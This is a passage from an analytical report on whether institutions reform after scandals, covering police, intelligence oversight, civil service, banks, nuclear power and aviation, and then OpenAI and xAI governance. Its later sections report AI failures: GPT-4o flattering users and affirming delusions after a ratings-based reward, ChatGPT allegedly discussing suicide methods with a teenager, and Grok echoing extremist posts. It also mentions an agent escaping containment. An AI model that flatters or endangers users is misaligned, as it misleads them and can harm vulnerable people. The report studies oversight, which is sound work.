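Sherman himself stressed that the evidence is only suggestive. He had only one year of data after Central City's later scandal, and in Newburgh criminal convictions removed 23% of the officers at once, which could explain the improvement there without any new policy. In his review of *Scandal and Reform*, Sherman's book on the same four departments, the sociologist Gary Marx called the data "rather thin" but found the conclusions reasonable. Marx also noted the costs Sherman considered, including lower morale, limits on officers' civil liberties and a shift from organised to individual corruption.

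### Intelligence services and the problem of secrecy

Secrecy makes intelligence services even harder to oversee, since legislators may not know that anything has gone wrong. Congress mostly left the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) alone for decades after creating it in 1947. Then in December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had spied on American antiwar activists. The Senate set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church, which exposed plots to assassinate foreign leaders, the secret opening of mail and the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King.

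The Senate then created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House created one in 1977. President Ford banned political assassinations by executive order, and his attorney general restricted the FBI's domestic investigations. In 1978 Congress required the government to get a special court's approval for national security wiretaps in the United States. But Congress failed to pass a general law defining what the agencies could do. Later attorneys general loosened the FBI rules, and after September 2001 the Bush administration wiretapped some people without going to the court. Despite these setbacks, the committees and the court still exist, so these are among the more durable crisis reforms.

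Loch Johnson, a political scientist who had worked for the Church investigation, based his "shock theory" of oversight on this history. Slick (2018) describes the cycle in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, a review of Johnson's book *Spy Watching*. A shock leads to a short, well-publicised investigation and sometimes new laws. Congress watches the agencies closely for a time, then turns its attention elsewhere. Monitoring lapses, and the next scandal becomes more likely. E-International Relations identifies four such waves, prompted by domestic spying in the 1970s, covert action in Latin America in the 1980s, the September 2001 attacks, and the conduct of the war on terror.

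Intelligence agencies do not always welcome oversight, even in quiet periods. The Washington Times' *Spy Watching* (2018) recounts a 1984 dinner at which Johnson asked the CIA director, William Casey, what role Congress should play in intelligence. Casey replied, with an expletive, that Congress should stay out of his business.

Johnson concluded that sustained media attention sets off intensive investigations. But after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked details of mass surveillance in 2013, months of front-page coverage produced only a modest change in the law. González's theory may explain why. Neither party had much to gain from attacking the other, because Americans disagreed about the surveillance and leaders of both parties had supported it.

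Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that legislators can have good reason to wait for trouble. They compared two ways to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators themselves inspect a sample of the agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine the agency's decisions, complain and go to court, and they step in when someone raises a problem. The second method takes less of legislators' time and concentrates on harms that matter to voters, who may then reward legislators for helping.

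Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints, depends on people knowing they have been harmed. A company that loses a licence will complain, but someone whose letters the CIA secretly opens has no reason to. The method therefore suits intelligence services badly, and legislators who rely on it will hear mainly from journalists and leakers. Legislators can also start oversight themselves. Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* cites the political scientist Joel Aberbach's finding that members of Congress gained stronger incentives to do so in the 1970s, and that formal hearings became common.

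The years before September 2001 are a test of how much intelligence agencies reform without a large shock. Amy Zegart's *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005) examined twelve major unclassified studies published after the Cold War, which made 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence. By the time of the attacks, the government had fully carried out 35 of them, about 10%, and had done nothing about 268. Congress had set up one of the study commissions after the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, so even a serious scandal had not been enough to get that commission's proposals adopted.

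Zegart's count gives every recommendation the same weight, so it can't show whether the 35 were important. They are still evidence against the claim that nothing changes without a disaster. In 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies, an idea reformers had promoted for decades. But Congress did not consolidate its overlapping oversight committees as the 9/11 Commission had urged, a change that would have taken power from some members.

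### Civil services and reform without a shock

In the nineteenth century, the party that won a presidential election gave thousands of federal jobs to its supporters. Reformers had proposed hiring by examination since the 1860s. In July 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed the Republican Party owed him a diplomatic post, shot President James Garfield, who died that September. Most short histories mention nothing between the assassination and the Pendleton Act, which introduced competitive examinations.

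But Congress did not pass the act for more than a year. The Republicans lost the House of Representatives in November 1882, and the outgoing Congress approved the bill within weeks of returning. President Chester Arthur signed it in January 1883. As in Buenos Aires, a murder was followed by a long delay, a lost election and then a quick reform. The Republicans also had a selfish reason to act, since they might lose the presidency in 1884 and the new rules would protect some of their existing appointees.

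The act at first covered only about a tenth of federal jobs. Presidents kept extending it, often shortly before leaving office, to stop their successors from dismissing their appointees. The assassination may explain why the law passed in 1883, but its eventual spread to most federal jobs owes more to presidents protecting their appointees.

Barbara Geddes argued in *Politician's Dilemma* (1994), a study of Latin American democracies, that reform can come from party competition alone. Politicians use government jobs to win votes, so a party that gives up its jobs while its rival keeps its own will lose ground. If each job brings in ten votes, and one party controls 800 jobs and the other 200, then hiring on merit would lose the first party 8,000 votes and the second 2,000, so the first will block it. If each party controls 500 jobs, both would lose 5,000 votes and neither would fall behind.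 Even a little credit from voters who want better public services could then make reform worthwhile.

Colombia passed a civil service reform in 1958, when its two main parties had just agreed to divide government posts equally. That fits her argument, but the agreement also ended a decade of civil conflict and a military government, so the reform still followed a crisis. Her theory explains why parties would vote for a reform better than it explains why they do so in a given year.

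Geddes and González seem to disagree about whether strong competition between parties is enough for reform because they describe different harms to politicians. Hiring on merit takes jobs from the parties, but if they lose equally, neither gains an advantage. A governor who reforms the police risks retaliation from them, and that risk is no smaller because the opposition would have faced it too.

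### How far the comparison with AI firms goes

Lindblom was writing about business, so the idea of structural power extends easily to AI firms that governments rely on. The problem also exists inside a firm, where the board depends on researchers who understand the models better than it does and who can leave. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

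González's four types of reform also apply to AI firms. OpenAI's embedded assessors are a marginal reform because they can examine its work but cannot stop it. More monitoring of AI agents is an operational reform. Taking away the chief executive's power to override the Safety Advisory Group would be structural, and a regulator able to block a release would be external oversight. A marginal reform can still be useful if it lets outsiders discover a problem and raise the alarm. Sherman's results suggest checking any of these reforms about two years after the scandal to see whether the firm is still searching for violations or only answering complaints.

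Elections are the largest difference between these public bodies and AI firms. Duhalde acted when voters had just punished his party and could soon punish him. An AI firm's executives answer to boards, investors, customers and courts, none of which has to reach a public verdict on a fixed date. The people harmed may not be customers. Unlike police forces, AI firms also have competitors. A rival could use a scandal to attract buyers who care about security, as an opposition party would use it to attract voters, but it can also gain by being faster and less careful.

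A government can often buy AI from another company, whereas a governor can't quickly replace a police force. This weakens any one firm's leverage over the government, but not the industry's if all the firms resist the same rule. Firms and their researchers can also relocate, which a police force cannot do.

Geddes's argument may fit AI firms better than González's, since closely matched firms could each accept a costly safeguard if their rivals had to adopt it too. But the politicians in her argument could pass a law that bound both parties. Competing firms would need a regulator or an enforceable agreement to be equally sure that the others would comply.

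## Do firms in other hazardous industries learn from disasters, and for how long?

Drug makers, banks and chemical companies have investors, competitors and products to launch, just as AI firms do. Many become more careful after a disaster, but some carry on as before. The extra care tends to fade unless somebody with power over the firm keeps checking.

### Drug companies after a serious error

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) developed a theory of how organisations learn and then forget by studying NASA's loss of the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The researchers tested it on every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of these 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in those years, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines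 Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Such an error could lead to a drug being withdrawn for safety reasons, the FDA refusing to approve a new drug, or a drug's label getting a new boxed warning.

The researchers measured a company's focus on innovation by its patent applications, and its focus on safety by its drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. After a serious error, patent applications fell significantly while testing and articles rose. The effect on safety then weakened, and companies turned to other activities, which led to new errors. Polidoro told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample showed a company doing equally well at both goals.

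These measures show where a company put its effort, not how safe its drugs were. Some of the pattern could also have causes other than learning and forgetting. A regulator may demand extra trials after a withdrawal, and those trials eventually end. A company that has lost a product may have less money for new research. Eight years is also a short time to observe a full cycle of learning and forgetting.

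The researchers say companies forget because employees who remember the error leave, new executives arrive, reorganisations break up old arrangements, and investors grow impatient. A long period without errors also makes people complacent. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* adds that early success in preventing a repeat creates a false sense of security. Each year without an error therefore leaves a good safety team with less evidence that the company needs it.

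If a firm's extra attention to safety after an accident halved every two years, about 71% of it would remain after one year, 18% after five and 3% after ten. The two-year figure is invented, and a firm with frequent accidents would keep renewing its attention.

*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, assumes the same kind of decay in a computer simulation, with attention falling at a rate proportional to how much is left. A worse error produces a higher peak of attention, but it always fades. Safety knowledge builds up slowly, keeps rising for a while after attention has peaked, and then declines. The simulation contains no new data, so it can only show what follows from its assumptions. If they are roughly right, a firm may look most competent at safety when its interest in safety is already falling.

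### Rockets and banks

Organisations that launch rockets seem to learn well from disasters. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, separated the effects of past failures and past successes on later launches. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the lessons of failure faded more slowly. The size of a failure and the organisation's earlier experience also affected how much it learned.

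Rocketry is an unusually good setting for learning. Rocket failures are "high profile and hard to conceal" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). Engineers usually know within minutes that a launch has failed, and the next launch tests their repair. The data may slightly overstate how much the industry learns, since a programme that keeps losing rockets is likely to lose its funding and stop launching.

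Banks get much slower feedback. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world rushed to sell risky assets. US Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) examines whether the banks hurt most in 1998 were better prepared for the next crisis, using 347 American financial firms, mostly banks, that existed both in 1998 and at the end of 2006. The worst-hit banks should have done better than others in 2007–08 if they had learned from 1998, and worse if they had kept a fragile business model.

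Each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998 was associated with a further annualised loss of 0.66 percentage points between July 2007 and December 2008. A 1998 return one standard deviation lower, or about 12.5 percentage points, was also associated with a 5-point higher chance of failure, compared with an average of 7.5%. The worst-performing fifth of banks in 1998 accounted for most of the effect on share prices, which appeared only among banks of above-median size.

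The relationship was no different at banks that had the same chief executive in both crises, which suggests that reckless chief executives who stayed in the job don't explain it. The banks that did badly twice tended to rely more on short-term borrowing, have more debt relative to their equity and grow faster. Fahlenbrach and colleagues allow that these banks may have understood the risk and kept the business model because it was profitable between crises. An AI developer can likewise learn exactly what caused an accident and still decide that the remedy costs too much.

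One exception was a Goldman Sachs executive who remembered 1998 and got permission in 2004 to replace some of the bank's short-term funding with longer-term borrowing. But executives' own accounts of what they learned are unreliable. The chief executive of Lehman Brothers said "We learned a ton in '98" in March 2008, six months before the bank collapsed.

The rocket and bank studies are compatible because they measure different things. A launch organisation mostly has to fix a fault that everyone wants fixed, whereas a bank has to give up profitable business to protect itself from a crisis that may not come for ten years. AI firms face both kinds of problem. Everyone at a firm is likely to want to close the hole through which an agent escaped, but delaying a model that rivals are about to match could mean giving up business, as a bank does when it turns down a profitable loan.

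### Whether strong risk functions help

Even if banks seldom learn from a crisis, their internal oversight might still protect them in the next one. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, using 72 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) that together held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007.

They built an index of the strength of each company's risk management from six facts:

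- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average.

A statistical method called principal component analysis combined the six into one score, so the researchers did not have to choose the weights themselves.

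Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis years. They also had lower "tail risk", the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk.

That comparison can't show that the risk managers caused the difference, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also compared each company with itself over time, from 1995 to 2010. Tail risk was lower in the year after a company's score rose. The company might still have become more cautious for some other reason, and so both strengthened its risk management and taken fewer risks. Further statistical tests suggested that this was not the whole explanation, but the researchers admit that the two explanations are very hard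 to separate.

The study also shows why having an oversight function is a poor measure of its strength. Only 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer in 1994. By 2008 all of them did, yet some fared far worse in the crisis than others. Even in 2009, fewer than half had a chief risk officer among their five best-paid executives. An outsider could similarly ask how much authority an AI firm's head of safety and its board's safety committee have.

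Scores rose across the industry after 1999. The 1998 crisis may have contributed, but so may a 1999 law that let banks enter new lines of business. The companies with the worst losses in 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than the others did, and their scores remained lower on average.

### Three reforms that followed disasters

American nuclear utilities, NASA and the chemical industry all created new safety arrangements after famous accidents, but the consequences for people who ignored those arrangements differed greatly.

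In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. They feared that one more serious accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared danger.

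INPO's teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The public does not see the grades, but the utilities' chief executives learn them at a private annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. Grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. If these pressures fail, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can close the plant.

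Rees shows how much INPO relied on that last threat. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after INPO's founding, though the regulator also became stricter. INPO's inspections could still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Still, INPO has kept inspecting plants for more than forty years, far longer than attention to Three Mile Island could have lasted by itself.

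AI firms would find it hard to copy INPO's sharing of safety lessons because they sell to the same customers. Most utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area, so a utility that shared a lesson gave nothing away to a competitor.

NASA strengthened its safety oversight after the Challenger accident, at least on paper. The presidential commission found that the agency's safety staff had been too weak and too dependent on the managers whose work they checked. In 1986 NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator.

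But much of the safety staff at NASA's centres still got its funding from the programmes it was supposed to check. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990. Over the following decade the shuttle programme cut its workforce by about 40% and handed more of the work to contractors.

When the shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety organisation still lacked the independence, authority and resources it needed.

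People often cite the two shuttle losses as an example of forgetting, but the auditors' criticism suggests that NASA also never finished the reform, since the funding problem was there four years after Challenger. Reminders and training may help an organisation that has forgotten a lesson, but they will not help safety staff whose budget depends on the people they may need to overrule.

The chemical industry's reform had the weakest enforcement. In December 1984, a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. It came from a pesticide plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept codes on preventing accidents, reducing pollution and informing nearby residents. But for more than a decade, the American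 programme did not require outside inspectors to check that members followed the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic-release figures that plants had to publish under a law Congress passed after Bhopal. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argued that without penalties, a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for.

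But Responsible Care was also meant to prevent accidents like Bhopal, not just reduce pollution. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Perhaps companies followed the codes where an accident would badly hurt the company, and neglected them where the harm fell mostly on others. If so, AI firms' voluntary rules should work best against failures that would damage the firm. The American association later began requiring outside certification.

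### Limits set before an accident

Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, was one of biologists' most promising techniques, and they agreed to restrict it before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria related to those that live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments.

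About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

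Asilomar is a strong counterexample to the claim that reform needs a crisis. The scientists arguably had an earlier scare to learn from, because the same monkey virus had contaminated polio vaccine in the 1950s. But that contamination involved a different technology, and public anger about it did not prompt the 1974 letter.

The conditions at Asilomar were unusually favourable. The field was small, one government agency funded much of it, and companies had hardly begun to make money from it. Lawyers at the meeting also warned the scientists that they could be sued if someone got hurt. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared, so this loosening should not be counted as forgetting.

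### Near misses in aviation

Aviation is known for learning from near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their mistakes confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The system does not cover accidents or crimes.

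The system was created in response to a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the incident through United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to pilots at other airlines.

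The FAA began a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which had no power over their licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The national system followed the crash, so it counts as a crisis reform, but United's programme was already running before then. The national system has since let airlines and regulators correct problems without waiting for a fatal accident.

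AI laws that require firms to report serious incidents cover only part of what aviation collects, which is mostly mistakes that did no harm. Organisations also lose less when they learn from such mistakes than from serious incidents. Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen drew the same advice from his rocket research, suggesting that organisations learn from smaller, less damaging errors.

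Organizations can collect reports of near misses without acting on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had already come dangerously close there 85 times since October 2021. The FAA had the data, but it closed the helicopter route only after the collision.

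## What did scandals from 2023 to early 2026 change inside AI firms?

Scandals at OpenAI and at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, led to withdrawn contract terms, new tests, parental controls and one committee that can stop a model's release. Most of these changes fixed the specific problem that had embarrassed the firm and left the same people in charge. The committee is the main exception, and it may have kept its power only because OpenAI needed two state officials to approve a business deal.

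### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and the other four made the decision. The four said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the public no examples.

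The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not enough support to keep him out. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, the board's first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, campaigned to bring Altman back, and its second, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days of dismissing Altman, the board had agreed to his return.

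The agreement replaced most of the people who had tried to oversee Altman. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that WilmerHale concluded the old directors had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company. In March 2024 the board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees.

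People still disagree about whether this was a failure of safety oversight. OODAloop (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that it was "simply a breakdown in trust" and did not arise from concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check his account. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's governance expert, asked to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct. If the directors' complaints were accurate, Taylor's distinction between trust and safety is weak, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what it is told about safety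 reviews.

The crisis also led OpenAI to try to remove the power its board had used. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's restructuring effort to Sam Altman's dismissal and return. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI also had a financial motive, because $6.6 billion raised in late 2024 would have become debt unless it converted to a more ordinary company, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

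OpenAI's nonprofit kept its power over the company, for reasons that had little to do with Sam Altman's firing and reinstatement in November 2023. Altman is still chief executive, and any director who considers dismissing him now knows that most of the directors who did so in 2023 lost their board seats.

### The departures and exit terms of May 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Both announced their departures in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining researchers elsewhere in the company.

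In the same week, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose that they had made the promise. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained similar provisions and his signature.

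Six days after Piper's first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to disparage the company. This was a real reform because it changed written terms, addressed the specific harm and let former employees speak again, though it required little of OpenAI. The change spread to Anthropic, a rival Piper had not written about, which said that July that it had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and was removing them.

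Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more in June. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on firms to make four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that prevent people from criticising a firm over risks
- to offer an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation
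- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already dropped its exit terms and set up its hotline, but a company hotline is very different from a channel to an independent organisation. California's SB 53 later gave some employees legal protection if they report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

On 28 May, eleven days after Leike's post, the board created the Safety and Security Committee, whose first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on the committee, so it was unlikely to overrule him, and at that point it looked like a symbolic response.

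In September 2024 the board made the committee independent of management. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

Leike had complained about computing power and priorities at OpenAI, and the board committee addressed neither complaint. Judged by what happened to the original demand, this was policy substitution, as in the police reforms in Colombia and São Paulo. Unlike those reforms, OpenAI's gave a committee a power that management could not simply override.

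### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's plan to restructure could have undone the committee's independence. The plan also gave two state officials leverage over the company that they had not gained from the scandals.

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the history. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 after news of the planned conversion. Under pressure from her and from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a social purpose as well as profit. Jennings and Bonta let the deal go ahead that October on a number of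 conditions, including these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair stays off the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
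- Within a year, a second nonprofit director must also stay off the company's board.

The clause about thresholds matters because a company's framework may not cover the harm in question. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with severe dangers such as cyberattacks, so a chatbot can encourage a user's delusions without crossing any of its thresholds.

These conditions preserved power the committee already had. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office says the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and cites a board resolution of 15 September 2024 for its powers. Jennings opened her review the following month. California's influence is harder to rule out. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta says his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which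 would put the start in spring 2024. OpenAI may have strengthened the committee partly with him in mind, though no public evidence shows that it did.

The attorneys general made the committee's power much harder to take away. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes over it. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive can approve a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework.

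Some evidence suggests that the committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes testimony that Kolter gave in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models he meant or how long they were delayed, so it is hard to tell how much the delays affected OpenAI.

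The coalition found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. OpenAI has also not published the contract that is supposed to give the committee its right of approval. It is unclear whether the committee knew about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee that September. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, says his appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on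 track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

An early critic of the deal, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that objection, but two delays are limited evidence of control when their effect on the business is unknown. A dispute in which the committee held back a model that management badly wanted to release would be much stronger evidence.

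### Harm to ChatGPT's users

On 25 April 2025, seven months after the committee became independent, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, praised bad ideas and agreed with people who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its mistake. Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding the answers they want. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

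The company then promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good. This formally gave the testers' judgement more weight, but management, not the testers, would still decide whether a concern was serious enough to block a launch.

Not all users wanted a model that flattered them less. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. A safety measure that makes a product less pleasant can drive customers away, and publicity then adds to the pressure on the company to reverse it.

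Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It denies responsibility for his death.

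Five weeks later OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive a warning if the system detects signs of serious distress. In October the company expanded its pre-release model tests to cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide. It later began estimating users' ages to apply stricter rules to teenagers.

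The lawsuit probably sped up these changes, but OpenAI had already begun some related work. Three weeks before the Raines sued, it announced reminders to take breaks and said it was consulting doctors about how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress.

The Raines had asked the court to order parental controls, age checks and regular audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI introduced the first two itself but not the audits, the only one of the three that would have given an outsider power over the company. This too looks like policy substitution, though a defendant contesting a case has an ordinary legal reason not to volunteer for court supervision.

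The changes also let parents switch off features for a child who agrees to link accounts, but gave them no say over what OpenAI releases. In September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths connected with ChatGPT. California's memorandum the next month committed the company to keep reducing risks to teenagers but set no measurable standard.

Litigation has grown since then. At least eight states were suing OpenAI by November 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

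### Grok and a company controlled by its founder

xAI is a good test of whether repeated scandals eventually produce lasting reform, because it had several within a year and one man controls the company. Its chatbot, Grok, answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network, so its failures become public at once.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish these prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

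In early July xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and removed the instruction. It later apologised, blaming code that for 16 hours had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

The May reforms did help outsiders understand the July failure. Because xAI now published its prompts, reporters quickly found the new instruction. But the review rule, which protects against employees acting alone, could not have prevented the failure if the company's leaders wanted the instruction, and xAI never described the instruction as unauthorised.

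The next day xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, without the kind of safety report its rivals normally publish. It released one in August, along with the final version of its safety framework. xAI had published a draft of the framework in February and missed its own May deadline for finishing it, so that work began before the scandal, although the August releases look like a response to it.

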